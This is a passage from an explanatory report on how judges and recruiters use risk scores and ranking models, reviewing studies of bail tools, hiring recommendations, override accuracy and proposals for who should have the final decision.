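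The organisation a judge works in also affects how the judge uses a score. According to a summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute of research on judges who resisted a risk tool, judges differ widely in how far they follow recommendations, contrary to the common assumption that people rely on such tools uncritically. The summary attributes the resistance partly to influences within the courts. This fits the findings from Kentucky, where the effect of the advice depended more on the county of arrest than on differences in how any one judge treated Black and white defendants.

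Judges seem to rely less on a score as they gain experience with it. Virginia's judges used the scores less as the years passed, and Stevenson and Doleac take this as a sign that the judges didn't find them useful. The judges had some reason, since even under ideal conditions the best predictions that Stevenson and Doleac could build explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending. Judges also seldom learn that a release the tool recommended went well, but they are likely to hear about one that went badly. Kentucky's early gains also eroded. Albright's data stop in June 2013, two years after the reform, so they cannot show whether the effect of the recommendation lasted. An agency that evaluates a new score in its first few months will probably measure more influence than the score will have later.

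## How scores and rankings change the decisions of recruiters

Researchers could follow Kentucky's judges for years because courts keep records of the score, the advice and the outcome, but employers seldom share such records. In a statement from the University of Washington (2025), Aylin Caliskan, who studies bias in AI there, called access to real hiring data "almost impossible". Most evidence about recruiters therefore comes from experiments with invented or borrowed applicants.

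A bail judge decides about one defendant at a time, while a recruiter compares many applicants and picks a few. A model can therefore affect which applicants a recruiter looks at, as well as what she thinks of them.

### A list that recruiters could skip

Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal and recruitment agency, is an exception to the secrecy. Its recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contact people who might suit a vacancy. In 2023 the company added a model that suggests 100 candidates before the recruiter starts searching, and the recruiter can go through the list or skip it. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analyses 58,765 vacancies that recruiters handled between April 2023 and July 2025, with about 1.35 million contacts. Kaya had access to the data because of a job at Jobindex.

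Kaya and Bogers measured gender fairness with a parity ratio, which is the share of available women whom recruiters contacted divided by the share of available men they contacted. If recruiters contact 100 of every 10,000 men and 81 of every 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.81. A ratio of 1 means they contact women and men at the same rate. Under an American rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign, though Kaya and Bogers use this threshold only as an illustration. Their main figures compare women and men across the whole database, without adjusting for occupation or qualifications. A month with many vacancies for electricians, who are mostly men, would therefore lower the ratio even if every recruiter were fair.

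| How the candidates were chosen | Vacancies | Parity ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Manual search only, list skipped | 21,695 | 0.813 |
| Top of the model's list, no human (hypothetical) | 58,765 | 0.699 |
| List consulted, then manual search | 37,070 | 0.854 |
| – of these, contacted from the list | 37,070 | 0.791 |
| – of these, found by searching afterwards | 37,070 | 0.876 |

In the hypothetical row, the company writes automatically to the model's top-ranked candidates, as many for each vacancy as the recruiter actually contacted. For the vacancies where recruiters opened the list, its top candidates had a ratio of 0.710 and the people recruiters contacted from it had a ratio of 0.791, so recruiters partly corrected the model's tilt towards men. This is the most solid comparison in the study, because both ratios come from the same vacancies.

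It is less clear how recruiters did so, since Jobindex hides candidates' names, photos, birth dates and gender from them. Kaya and Bogers suggest that closer attention to candidates explains it. In manual searches, the ratio was 0.687 among candidates whose summaries recruiters saw, 0.693 among those they clicked on, and 0.813 among those they contacted. The model may have learned its skew from the years when recruiters could still see names and photos.

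Kaya and Bogers conclude that the combination is more than the sum of its parts, because it has a higher ratio than manual search alone. That claim is much less certain, because recruiters chose when to consult the list, often according to how difficult the job looked and which sector it was in. The ratio comparing women with men within each field differed greatly between sectors, at 0.59 for electricians and 2.43 for medical secretaries. If recruiters skipped the list more often for jobs where women are scarce, manual search would look worse than it is.

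The model produced a list for every vacancy, whether or not a recruiter opened it, so the lists provide a rough check on whether the vacancies themselves differed. The full lists of 100 had an average ratio of 0.659 where recruiters consulted them and 0.642 overall, which implies about 0.61 where recruiters skipped them. Skipping a list cannot change its contents, so this gap of nearly 0.05 reflects the vacancies. It is larger than the gap between combined and manual recruiting, which is 0.041. (The paper's text gives 0.063, but that is the gap between searches made after seeing the list and searches made without it.) Differences between the jobs could therefore account for the entire apparent benefit of combined recruiting.

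Candidates responded positively to about 15% of contacts. The response was, if anything, very slightly better for vacancies with a higher parity ratio, so there is no sign that more balanced lists were less relevant, though Jobindex doesn't learn who eventually gets hired. Differences between individual recruiters explained only 2.7% of the variation in the ratio, perhaps because everyone uses the same search tool, so retraining a few bad recruiters there would achieve very little.

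### Biased advice between equal candidates

Researchers have to vary the bias in a recommendation themselves to find out what effect it has. In the 2025 experiment reported in *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues gave 528 people in the United States a series of job descriptions with five résumés each. Participants had four minutes to choose three candidates for interview. Two of the candidates were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. Earlier raters had judged these four candidates' work histories about equally good. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified and was included to check that participants were paying attention. All the candidates were men, and names and memberships of student or heritage associations signalled race.

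Participants first chose without advice. Then, in three rounds presented in random order, they saw recommendations with no racial bias, moderate bias or severe bias. The recommendations were simulated, but the moderate bias matched the rates at which three language models favoured White candidates in a trial ranking of résumés. Other participants saw the same biases in the opposite direction. To pass the attention check, participants had to pick three of the four qualified people, so everyone who passed had favoured one group by two to one. The results for high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner or construction manager, were as follows.

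| Recommendations | How often they favoured White candidates | Estimated chance of choosing more White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against White candidates | 0% | 9% |

The pattern was similar for low-status jobs, though people resisted severe bias a little more. When every recommendation favoured White candidates, people chose White candidates 85% of the time.

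The Jobindex ratio helps to show how large these effects are. At 75%, White candidates get an average of 1.75 of the three interview places and candidates from the other group get 1.25, which is a parity ratio of 0.71. The ratio is 0.58 under severe bias towards White candidates and about 1 without advice. It could not fall below 0.5, because participants had to invite at least one person from each group.

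The four candidates were equally good by design, so a participant who took the advice passed over nobody better. The recommendation worked as a tie-breaker, and nothing in the résumés showed that any single recommendation was wrong, so this isn't automation bias in the strict sense. The result is still worrying, because someone reviewing one vacancy can't see a bias made up entirely of defensible choices, and each participant saw only one round at each strength.

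Neither participants' stated beliefs about race and status nor their scores on an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people pair racial groups with high or low status, improved the prediction of their choices. These measures would have improved it if participants had adhered selectively, following the advice when it matched their own attitudes. Scepticism about the tool protected people only partly. Among those who called the recommendations unimportant, severe bias changed choices by about 4 percentage points when it matched familiar stereotypes and by 49 when it ran against them. Wilson and colleagues suspect that people noticed the kind of bias they had heard of but missed the other kind.

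### Professionals who knew the model might discriminate

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* reports a similar study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The applicants were 528 members of the public who had already spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers and had decided how much of a loan to repay. The human-resources staff earned more if the person they hired had solved more sums, and the bankers earned more if their borrower had repaid more.

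Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, seeing their gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. One group decided without a model. A second saw grades from a "generic" model that used gender and nationality, and a third saw grades from a "fair" model that left them out. The researchers told participants which model they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

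The warning made no visible difference. Participants followed the two models equally, and neither very much. Even when the model put one applicant two grades above the other, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

The models had only a weak influence, but it still changed who was chosen. On their own, the professionals favoured women and Germans. With the fair model, the preference for women disappeared. The generic model, which favoured men and Germans, shifted choices towards men and reduced the chances of Italian applicants. It may have turned the preference for women into a bias against them, but *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), the full account of the experiment, says it mostly offset that preference, with a reversal among male participants. The EU Policy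 Lab (2025), the Commission unit behind the study, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination, and the experiment supports this conclusion.

The evidence on selective adherence is mixed. The generic model shifted male participants' choices towards men more than it shifted female participants' choices, which is consistent with selective adherence. But the researchers had also asked all participants beforehand what kind of applicant they preferred, and these preferences predicted choices about equally well with and without a model. If people had used the advice mainly to justify what they already wanted, their preferences would probably have predicted their choices better when they had a model.

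Human-resources staff also gained almost nothing in accuracy. The people they picked had solved 59 sums on average without a model and 60 with either one. If the staff had always followed the generic model, the average would have been 65, and with the fair model 61. The last two averages probably overstate how well the models work, because the researchers trained them on the same 528 people and kept no separate group for testing. Still, the staff did no better than if they had picked at random.

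They also had little idea how they were using the advice. People who said they had relied on the model did not follow it more often than people who said they hadn't, and participants gave the two models similar ratings for fairness. An employer may therefore learn very little by asking its recruiters how they use a tool.

Wilson's participants copied the advice closely, while the Italian and German professionals nearly ignored it. The likeliest explanation seems to be that Wilson's candidates were interchangeable, so participants had no reason of their own to prefer one. The professionals compared applicants who differed in age, schooling and income, and most had opinions about all of these. But the experiments also differed in pay, country and how the advice was displayed, and nobody has varied these one at a time.

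### Whether better advice makes recruiters lazy

Fabrizio Dell'Acqua thought a more accurate hiring tool could lead to worse decisions, because a recruiter who trusts the tool has less reason to read the résumé. In a simplified version of his model, a correct decision is worth 1 to the recruiter. Careful reading always reveals the right answer, but the effort reduces its value to her to 1 − C. Following advice that is right with probability a is worth a, so she reads only if a is below 1 − C. If C is 0.2, she reads every résumé and makes no mistakes when the tool is right 75% of the time, but when it is right 85% of the time, she stops reading and 15% of her decisions are wrong.

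Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested this on 181 freelance recruiters, who each judged 44 applications for a software job. He built the applications from an international survey that had measured adults' mathematical ability, and told recruiters to judge only that ability, so every decision had a right answer. Recruiters got either no tool or one that was right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time, and those with a tool knew how accurate it was. They could all earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. The first 12 applications were practice, with feedback, and the other 32 counted.

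Recruiters whose tool was 75% accurate spent longer on each résumé than those whose tool was 85% accurate, accepted its recommendation automatically less often, and judged more accurately. This result came from the experienced recruiters. They improved on the weaker tool more than novices did, but they did worse than novices with the perfect tool, so they must have overridden it.

The drop in effort is more convincing than the drop in accuracy. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculated from the paper's regression table that recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without a tool, 75.4% with the weaker one and 74.4% with the better one. The last two figures are practically the same. The weaker tool's advantage is narrowly significant, in the statistical sense, on a measure that also counts how confident recruiters felt. Besides giving different percentages, the instructions described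 one tool as performing "very well" and the other as performing "well", so the wording may have caused some of the effect.

Collins's figures also don't fit the title. A recruiter who really slept through the task, accepting every recommendation from the better tool, would have scored 85%. Since the decision was yes or no, every override either replaced a correct recommendation with a wrong one or the reverse. To fall from 85% to 74.4%, recruiters must have overridden at least 10 or 11 correct recommendations in every 100 applications. They put in less effort, but they still intervened a good deal, and on balance they made the results worse. Collins would take the human out of simple prediction tasks like this one. The recruiters had no information that the model lacked, whereas the Allegheny hotline workers had heard the caller.

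Managers who meet applicants in person presumably have information that a score leaves out. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied whether managers use it well at 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. The test graded applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire a yellow applicant when a green one was available. Among managers with similar applicants to choose from, those who made more of these exceptions hired people who left sooner. If the exceptions had mostly reflected good private information, their hires should have stayed at least as long as other managers' hires.

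This is better evidence than an online task because the jobs and consequences were real. But the firms did not randomise how much freedom managers had, so managers who often ignored the test may have lost staff for other reasons. Length of stay is also only one thing employers want. The finding concerns managers who overrode the test often, and it does not show that every override was a mistake.

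### A model that interviews but does not judge

In all of these studies, recruiters saw a model's recommendation about whom to prefer. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, instead used AI to conduct interviews. With a recruitment firm, they randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters evaluated every interview and decided whom to hire, using the interview and a standardised test.

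Interviews by the AI led to 12% more job offers than interviews by people, although professional recruiters had predicted otherwise. Because applicants were randomly assigned, this is much stronger causal evidence than the Jobindex comparison. If 100 applicants received offers in a human-led group, about 112 would in an AI-led group of the same size. People made the hiring decisions in both groups.

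The recruiter here can judge the applicant's own answers instead of just accepting or rejecting a verdict. She can weigh those answers against the test without having to disagree with anyone. Bias can still get in through the questions the voice agent asks or the way it responds to an unfamiliar accent, and a recruiter who hears only these interviews would struggle to notice it.

That advantage would shrink if the software also condensed the interview into a paragraph, because the recruiter could not weigh an answer that the summary left out. None of these experiments tested a written summary, so we can't assume it would work as well as the interview.

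### How far the results carry over to working recruiters

The effect of a list depends a good deal on whether recruiters can look beyond it. At Jobindex, the most balanced group of candidates came from searches that recruiters made after seeing the model's suggestions. An employer that buys a similar model but gives its recruiters no other way into the applicant pool is using the list as a filter, and should not expect the same results. The closest figure for that arrangement is the 0.791 among candidates contacted from the list itself, but even those recruiters knew they could search elsewhere.

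Scores and recommendations are riskiest when applicants seem similarly qualified. This usually happens near the cut-off of a shortlist, where several applicants would be suitable but only some can be interviewed. Wilson's result suggests that a human reviewer could follow a model's bias almost completely in these cases, even if the same reviewer would readily reject an absurd recommendation. A person hired to check that everyone on the shortlist is qualified would not catch this bias.

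The size of the effect among working recruiters remains uncertain. The largest group of Wilson's participants, 39%, had only a little experience in hiring or managing people. They received the same payment however well they chose, and they would never meet the person they picked. In 345 of the original 2,300 rounds, or 15%, they chose the plainly unqualified candidate. Wilson and colleagues excluded those rounds, but quite a few people were probably not reading closely, and inattentive people have more reason to rely on a recommendation. Hiring experience did not predict who resisted the bias, though the sample included too few professionals to test this well.

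The professionals in the other experiments were experienced but were not working under their normal conditions. The Joint Research Centre reduced each applicant to six attributes, and Dell'Acqua asked participants to judge mathematical ability from a CV. In interviews after the Centre's experiment, participants said that their value lay in assessing individual situations and "soft" qualities, which the task had given them no chance to do. They may be overestimating themselves, as the managers in *Discretion in Hiring* apparently did, but performing no better than chance on such a limited task does not show whether they are.

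How long recruiters have used a tool could also matter. An experiment lasts an hour or less, while Jobindex recruiters worked with the same model for more than two years. Over that period, the parity ratio rose for vacancies where they consulted the model's list, and Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters were learning the model's weaknesses. But the ratio at the top of the model's lists also rose, even though nobody had retrained it, so at least part of the improvement must have come from changes in the vacancies or in the CVs on file.

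Working recruiters also answer to an employer, which no online task reproduces. Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 professionals, who saw themselves as representing the company's view and put its interests ahead of their own idea of fairness when the two conflicted. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the algorithm. If a company pays for a ranking tool and never tells its recruiters when to disagree with it, they could reasonably conclude that following it is part of the job.

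## Choosing whether the human or the model has the last word

The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment would have made better decisions if they had been unable to overrule the more accurate tool. If accuracy were all that mattered, an employer in that position should let the model decide. Psychologists have made the same argument about experts in general since the 1950s.

### Formulas against experts

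In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of turning facts about a person into a forecast. In the clinical method an expert weighs the facts in her head, while in the mechanical method a fixed rule combines them. Both can use the same facts, including an expert's ratings of an interview, so the only question is whether the expert or the rule should combine them. Meehl reviewed about twenty studies, and in nearly all of them the rule did at least as well as the experts.

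Later reviews reached the same conclusion. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies from psychology and medicine and found mechanical forecasts about 10% more accurate than experts' on average. Depending on the analysis, the rule was clearly better in 33 to 47% of the studies and the experts in 6 to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate, which favours the rule if it costs less. For hiring, the closest evidence is *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013). When a formula combined what an employer knew about applicants, the result had a correlation of 0.44 with later job performance, compared with 0.28 when experts combined it, even though the experts knew the job and the organisation.

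Consistency seems to explain much of the gap. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe research on bail in which a model trained to imitate judges, rather than to predict crime, did better than the judges. The model had less information than they did, but it applied their usual habits to every case, without the variation that comes from fatigue or a vivid detail in the file.

Meehl also gave the best-known argument for letting an expert overrule a formula. If a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but someone learns that he has broken his leg, they should disregard the prediction. Allegheny County's hotline workers were in roughly this position, because they had heard the caller. But facts as decisive as a broken leg are rare, and an expert who is free to override the formula may start to see them too often.

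### The arithmetic of an override

Suppose a model makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 800 are right, and a reviewer overrides 100 of them. With only two possible answers, every override either fixes an error or makes one. If 40 of the overridden recommendations were wrong, the reviewer fixes 40 errors and makes 60, which leaves 780 right decisions. In general, if w of k overridden recommendations were wrong, the number of right decisions changes by 2w − k. When both kinds of error are equally harmful, overriding helps only if more than half of the overridden recommendations were wrong.

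This reviewer is twice as good as chance at finding mistakes, but her overrides still make the results worse. Overriding 100 cases at random would have caught about 20 errors and left 740 decisions right.

A reviewer's task gets harder as the model improves. If the model is right in 950 of 1,000 cases, it makes only 50 errors. A reviewer who corrects all 50 but also overrides 50 correct recommendations makes as many errors as the model did. Green found several policy documents warning that a decision may count as automated if people agree with the model too often. Under such a rule, staff who review a very accurate model could have to make decisions worse to prove they are involved.

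The calculation changes when one kind of error does more harm than the other. Suppose the reviewer overrides only rejections, and turning away a good applicant does three times as much harm as interviewing a weak one. Her 40 good overrides then prevent 120 units of harm and her 60 bad ones cause 60, so her overrides reduce harm overall. If each error she fixes would have done harm a, and each error she makes does harm b, overriding reduces harm when the share of overridden recommendations that were wrong is above b / (a + b), which is 25% here. The same record of overrides can therefore be good or bad, depending on which error the organisation considers worse.

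### Outcomes that nobody sees

This arithmetic requires knowing which recommendations were wrong, which is often impossible. A court finds out whether a defendant would miss a hearing only if it releases him, and an employer finds out how well someone works only by hiring her. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because earlier decisions determine which cases have a known outcome, or "label".

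The gaps are not random. If judges detain people partly because of factors the database doesn't record, those detained will be riskier than released people with identical records. A researcher who assumes the two groups are equally risky will then overestimate the model's performance.

Researchers can get around this problem when cases are randomly assigned to judges. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. Because assignment was random, the two groups of defendants should be alike. A researcher can take the 90 whom the lenient judge released, whose outcomes are known, and remove the 10 that a model ranks as riskiest. If the remaining 80 get into less trouble than the 80 whom the strict judge released, the model was better than the strict judge at choosing whom to detain.

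Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues used differences of this kind to study bail in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). They estimated that following a model's ranking could reduce crime, measured mainly as missed hearings, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. Racial disparities would also have narrowed. Judges gave too much weight to the current charge, so they often released high-risk people accused of something minor and detained low-risk people accused of something serious. Stricter judges drew their extra detainees from the whole range of risk, rather than detaining only the next-riskiest defendants.

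These gains come from a simulation, and they depend on judges having wanted only what the model was built to achieve. A judge may, for example, release a man so that he can keep his job. The law in this setting required judges to consider only risk, and the gains held up when Kleinberg and colleagues allowed for employment and marriage. But Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Rambachan (2024) reanalysed the data with weaker assumptions about what judges want, and found that giving the model only the decisions in which judges made systematic mistakes was a clear improvement, while the effect of giving it all the decisions depended on one's policy preferences. Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of the judges made such mistakes.

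### The few judges who beat the model

Kleinberg and colleagues compared a model with judges who did not have its advice. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied judges who had a score and could override it. The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city from October 2016 to March 2020. Judges overrode 18% of all recommendations, including 54% of those to detain and 12% of those to release.

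A judge who overrides the model may be more lenient than the people who set its threshold, which is not a mistake. To avoid counting leniency as error, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the model at the judge's own release rate. If she released 85% of defendants, they asked whether releasing the 85% with the lowest scores would have led to less misconduct. They estimated the missing outcomes for detained defendants by plotting judges' release rates against the misconduct rates of the people they released, then extending the line to a judge who released everyone. This step depended on random assignment. If they had only assumed the best or the worst about every detained defendant, the share of judges who did worse than the model could have been anything from 0% to 98%.

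In one study of judges who could override a model, 90% did no better than the model when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better in both accuracy and fairness. On average, the overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had picked their overrides at random.

Both groups of judges overrode the model about equally often, and for defendants with similar recorded facts. They differed in how they used information that the model lacked. The weaker judges were swayed by details such as an out-of-state address, which predicts little. They also detained more low-risk people after hearing the case of another defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. In a survey, they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges gave more to mental health, substance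 abuse and money.

The estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify the best 10% reliably, so it would be hard to let only those judges override the model. Background doesn't help much either, because the better judges resembled the others in experience, demographics and politics. They were less likely to have worked in law enforcement, but that alone hardly justifies giving them more power.

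These judges also had little chance to learn anything new, because they usually decided from a written report before a video hearing that lasted under five minutes. The results are strong evidence against hurried overrides based on a file, but much weaker evidence about an official who spends an hour with someone. The managers in *Discretion in Hiring* did meet their applicants, though, and those who made more exceptions to the test still hired people who left sooner.

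### A trial in which the score did worse

The randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, seems to point the other way. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court commissioners saw the PSA and its recommendation in a randomly chosen half of first hearings. They could impose cash bail or accept a signature bond, which requires no payment. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 of the cases, about 40% of the total. Commissioners made the recommended decision in 70% of cases without seeing the recommendation and in about 76% after seeing it. Their error rate did not change detectably. The first analysis of these data, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), had also found no significant improvement.

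An error here means imposing cash bail on someone who would have behaved on a signature bond, or giving a signature bond to someone who then misbehaves. Nobody can count the needless cash bails directly, but randomisation makes it possible to compare their number in the two halves, because each half should contain the same proportion of people who would behave on a signature bond. If commissioners give signature bonds to 60 such people per 100 cases in one half and 63 in the other, they imposed three fewer needless bails per 100 cases in the second half, however many such people there were in total.

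The trial had no group in which the score decided alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues had to work out what would have happened. The outcome is known when the score recommended cash bail and the commissioner chose a signature bond, but not when the score recommended a signature bond and the commissioner imposed cash bail, which happened in 9% of the cases decided without the score. For those cases, they calculated a range of possible results. Even allowing for that range, following the score alone would have led to more needless cash bail than the commissioners imposed.

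Whether this makes the commissioners better depends on c/m, the harm of a needless intervention divided by the harm of a missed case. The unaided commissioners were preferable when c/m was at least 0.35 for preventing violent offences and at least 1.63 for preventing missed hearings. Below those values the results were inconclusive, and the score was not clearly preferable at any ratio from 0.01 to 100.

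The Dane County comparison between commissioners and the PSA reflects strictness as well as prediction, so it does not show that commissioners predict better. In the cases decided without the score, the PSA would have recommended cash bail for 36% of people, and commissioners imposed it on 25%. Only about 5% of cases led to a new violent offence, so almost any rule that imposes bail more often will produce more needless bail, however well it ranks people. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed and compared only the rankings. The Dane County study compared commissioners with a local policy, and a different threshold might have removed much of that policy's disadvantage.

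Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave each defendant's record to Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, and told it to act as a Dane County judge. It too was harsher than the commissioners. The researchers had not trained it on local outcomes, so this is a weak test of what a purpose-built or newer model could do.

In the trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) found that the score changed some decisions. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for risk of a new arrest, the share who got a signature bond fell from 58% to 45%. But new offences, missed hearings, days in jail and racial disparities stayed about the same. Griffin and colleagues suspect that the PSA did a poor job of telling high-risk people from low-risk people in this county, and that bail barely affected behaviour. They estimate that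 only about 5% of people would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail. If they are right, giving the last word to the score rather than the commissioner would have made little difference to public safety.

### When two heads are worse than one

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled 106 experiments that tested people, AI and the two combined. The combination usually beat people working alone, but on average it did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, and the losses were concentrated in decision tasks. Combining them helped when people were better than the AI at the task, but made results worse than the AI's own when the AI was better. This makes sense, since someone who is worse than the model at a task will probably also be worse at judging when the model is wrong.

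*Putting a Human in the Loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) found that people were more willing to use an automated system if they could intervene, but that their interventions made it less accurate. Angelova and colleagues cite a study of radiologists by Agarwal and others (2023), in which a model's predictions did not improve diagnoses on average unless the radiologists also had contextual information about the patient.

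The experiments pooled by Vaccaro and colleagues predate today's models. Better models should make decisions by a human and a model together more accurate, but they also leave reviewers with fewer errors to find, so adding human review may well compare even less favourably with using the model alone.

### Reasons other than accuracy

A model can be accurate only about the outcome someone chose for it to predict. If the score in Virginia had been binding, judges could not have shown mercy to young offenders, which would have settled a dispute about the purpose of punishment in favour of preventing reoffending. A legislature could avoid this by writing leniency for the young into the rule, which would be more open than leaving it to each judge, but it can write in only the considerations it foresees.

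Many people also think they are owed individual consideration, even if it would not make the decision more accurate. Green describes a dilemma for officials such as social workers, who must treat everyone alike and also respond to each person's circumstances. A model's fixed rules serve the first aim at the expense of the second. This is a good argument for giving a person the last word on whether a child should stay with her parents, but a poor one for giving it to a manager who has only seconds for each application, because the applicant gets no real consideration from him either.

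A rejected person may want a reason that she can dispute, and a sum of several hundred weights doesn't give her one. But the reasons people give are less reliable than they look. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi mention a 1975 study in which judges said they weighed many factors when setting bail, but relied almost exclusively on the prosecutor's recommendation. A published points system like the PSA at least shows what counted. The duty to give reasons is therefore a strong objection to opaque models but a weaker one to simple rules.

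Consistency is a reason to give the model the last word. Studies of asylum and immigration cases have found extreme differences between the decisions of judges who received their cases at random, so an applicant's future can depend on luck. A binding rule removes that luck, but it also repeats any mistake in every office at once, although such a mistake is easier to correct if someone notices it.

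### What job seekers say they want

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, studied how much these considerations matter to the people being judged. They showed each of 1,919 American job seekers eight pairs of imaginary hiring systems and asked which system in each pair they would rather face. The systems' features varied at random, including the share of qualified applicants wrongly rejected (10%, 20% or 30%).

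| Change to the system | Rise in the chance that a job seeker chose it (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| AI screens first and a human decides among the rest, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| Human re-review after a rejection | 15.6 |
| Option of a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
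| Meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| Independent bias audit | 6.8 |

People valued re-review about equally at every error rate, and the same was true of the audit and the option of a human evaluation. If they had wanted re-review only to correct mistakes, they should have valued it more in systems that made more of them. Wang and colleagues think applicants care about procedure partly for its own sake, but acknowledge that people may also have doubted whether an appeal would work in a system that was wrong so often.

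Job seekers liked a system in which an AI screens applicants first almost as much as one in which a person decides every case. Perhaps many of them did not notice the difference. This is a little troubling, because an employer could win applicants' approval with a human role that does nothing for the people the AI screens out.

Members of an online panel made these choices between imaginary systems in which every safeguard was free and instant. The results show that job seekers want human involvement, but not that it protects them.

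### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green argues that leaving the final decision with a person often lets the wrong people escape blame, even though accountability seems an obvious reason to do it. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The technology companies and the police chief blamed sloppy investigators, although the chief himself had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators did make a bad mistake, but they had not chosen to buy the system or to use it almost entirely on Black suspects.

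Green sees a similar evasion in *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court case. The court allowed judges to use a commercial risk score in sentencing because they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that there is no reason to use a score that may never change a sentence, and that if it may, the court needed to ask whether the score was good enough to do so.

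Green would instead make the institution justify its choice before it uses a model. It would write a report showing that the model suits the decision and that any human oversight works when tested, ideally first with laypeople in a laboratory and then with the staff who will do the job. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the report. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar procedure for surveillance technology, which city departments cannot use without the council's consent. Some uses would be prohibited however accurate the model was. For the rest, Green proposes the following starting points.

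| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Model is not trustworthy | Mainly or only a human, with the model's help if research shows a benefit | Only a human |
| Model is trustworthy | Mainly or only the model | Mainly or only a human, with the model's help if research shows a benefit |

The evidence supports Green's pessimism about reviewers, though some reviewers do well. Workers in Allegheny County caught bad scores, and a tenth of the judges studied by Angelova and colleagues improved on the model, but the other 90% did worse than it did. Green, whose article was published before that study, accepts that better design could help, for example by having people make a preliminary decision before they see the model's advice. But he doubts that it can solve the problem, because an agency usually adopts a model for being better than its staff at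 prediction, and then asks the same staff to check its predictions.

A more serious objection is that Green makes human decision-making the default in three of the four boxes without requiring the agency to show that its staff decide well. The research from Meehl to Kleinberg suggests that unaided people are often the least accurate option. A test that applies only to new models could keep a bad process in place for years. Green notes that an agency which rejects a model can pursue other reforms, but his proposal does not require it to. It would be fairer to test the existing process and the proposed one against the same standard.

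Public approval also has limits, because voters may approve a harsh or inaccurate tool and a private employer has no electorate to ask. Approval also doesn't help a person whose case is later decided wrongly. The job seekers in Wang's experiment valued the chance of a re-review more than twice as much as an audit of the whole system. Institutional approval is a good way to decide whether to use a model, but people still need a way to challenge decisions made with it.

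### Conditions that favour each arrangement

Letting a model decide makes most sense when people agree on the goal, the organisation can measure the outcome, and a reviewer would have only the information the model uses. The organisation should also be willing to publish the rule, and a person with real authority should be able to reverse mistakes before they do lasting harm. Routine renewals and checks of fixed eligibility rules can meet these conditions. In such cases, a reviewer who may override the model at will is more likely to add errors than remove them.

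Human authority makes more sense when officials regularly learn important facts unavailable to the model, as the hotline workers did, or have to balance aims that no single score measures. It is also safer when nobody has tested the model on the local population. None of these conditions guarantees good decisions, so the organisation should still check how well its officials decide.

For the many decisions that fall in between, the organisation can limit the authority to override the model without abolishing it. It could let officials depart from the score only because of a specific fact that the model did not have, such as a broken leg, and not because of a hunch. Or it could let the model approve cases and leave every refusal to a person, as Norway's immigration directorate does for some applications. The second approach suits decisions in which a wrongful refusal is much worse than a wrongful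 approval, because a reviewer can then do more good than harm even if most of the refusals they reverse were correct.

Few hiring scores currently meet the conditions for binding authority. Employers rarely learn how the people they rejected would have performed, and some tools are trained on recruiters' past choices instead of job performance. The findings of Kuncel and colleagues support using a fixed formula to combine measures that are known to predict performance, but not giving the last word to a "fit" score that nobody has compared with later job performance.

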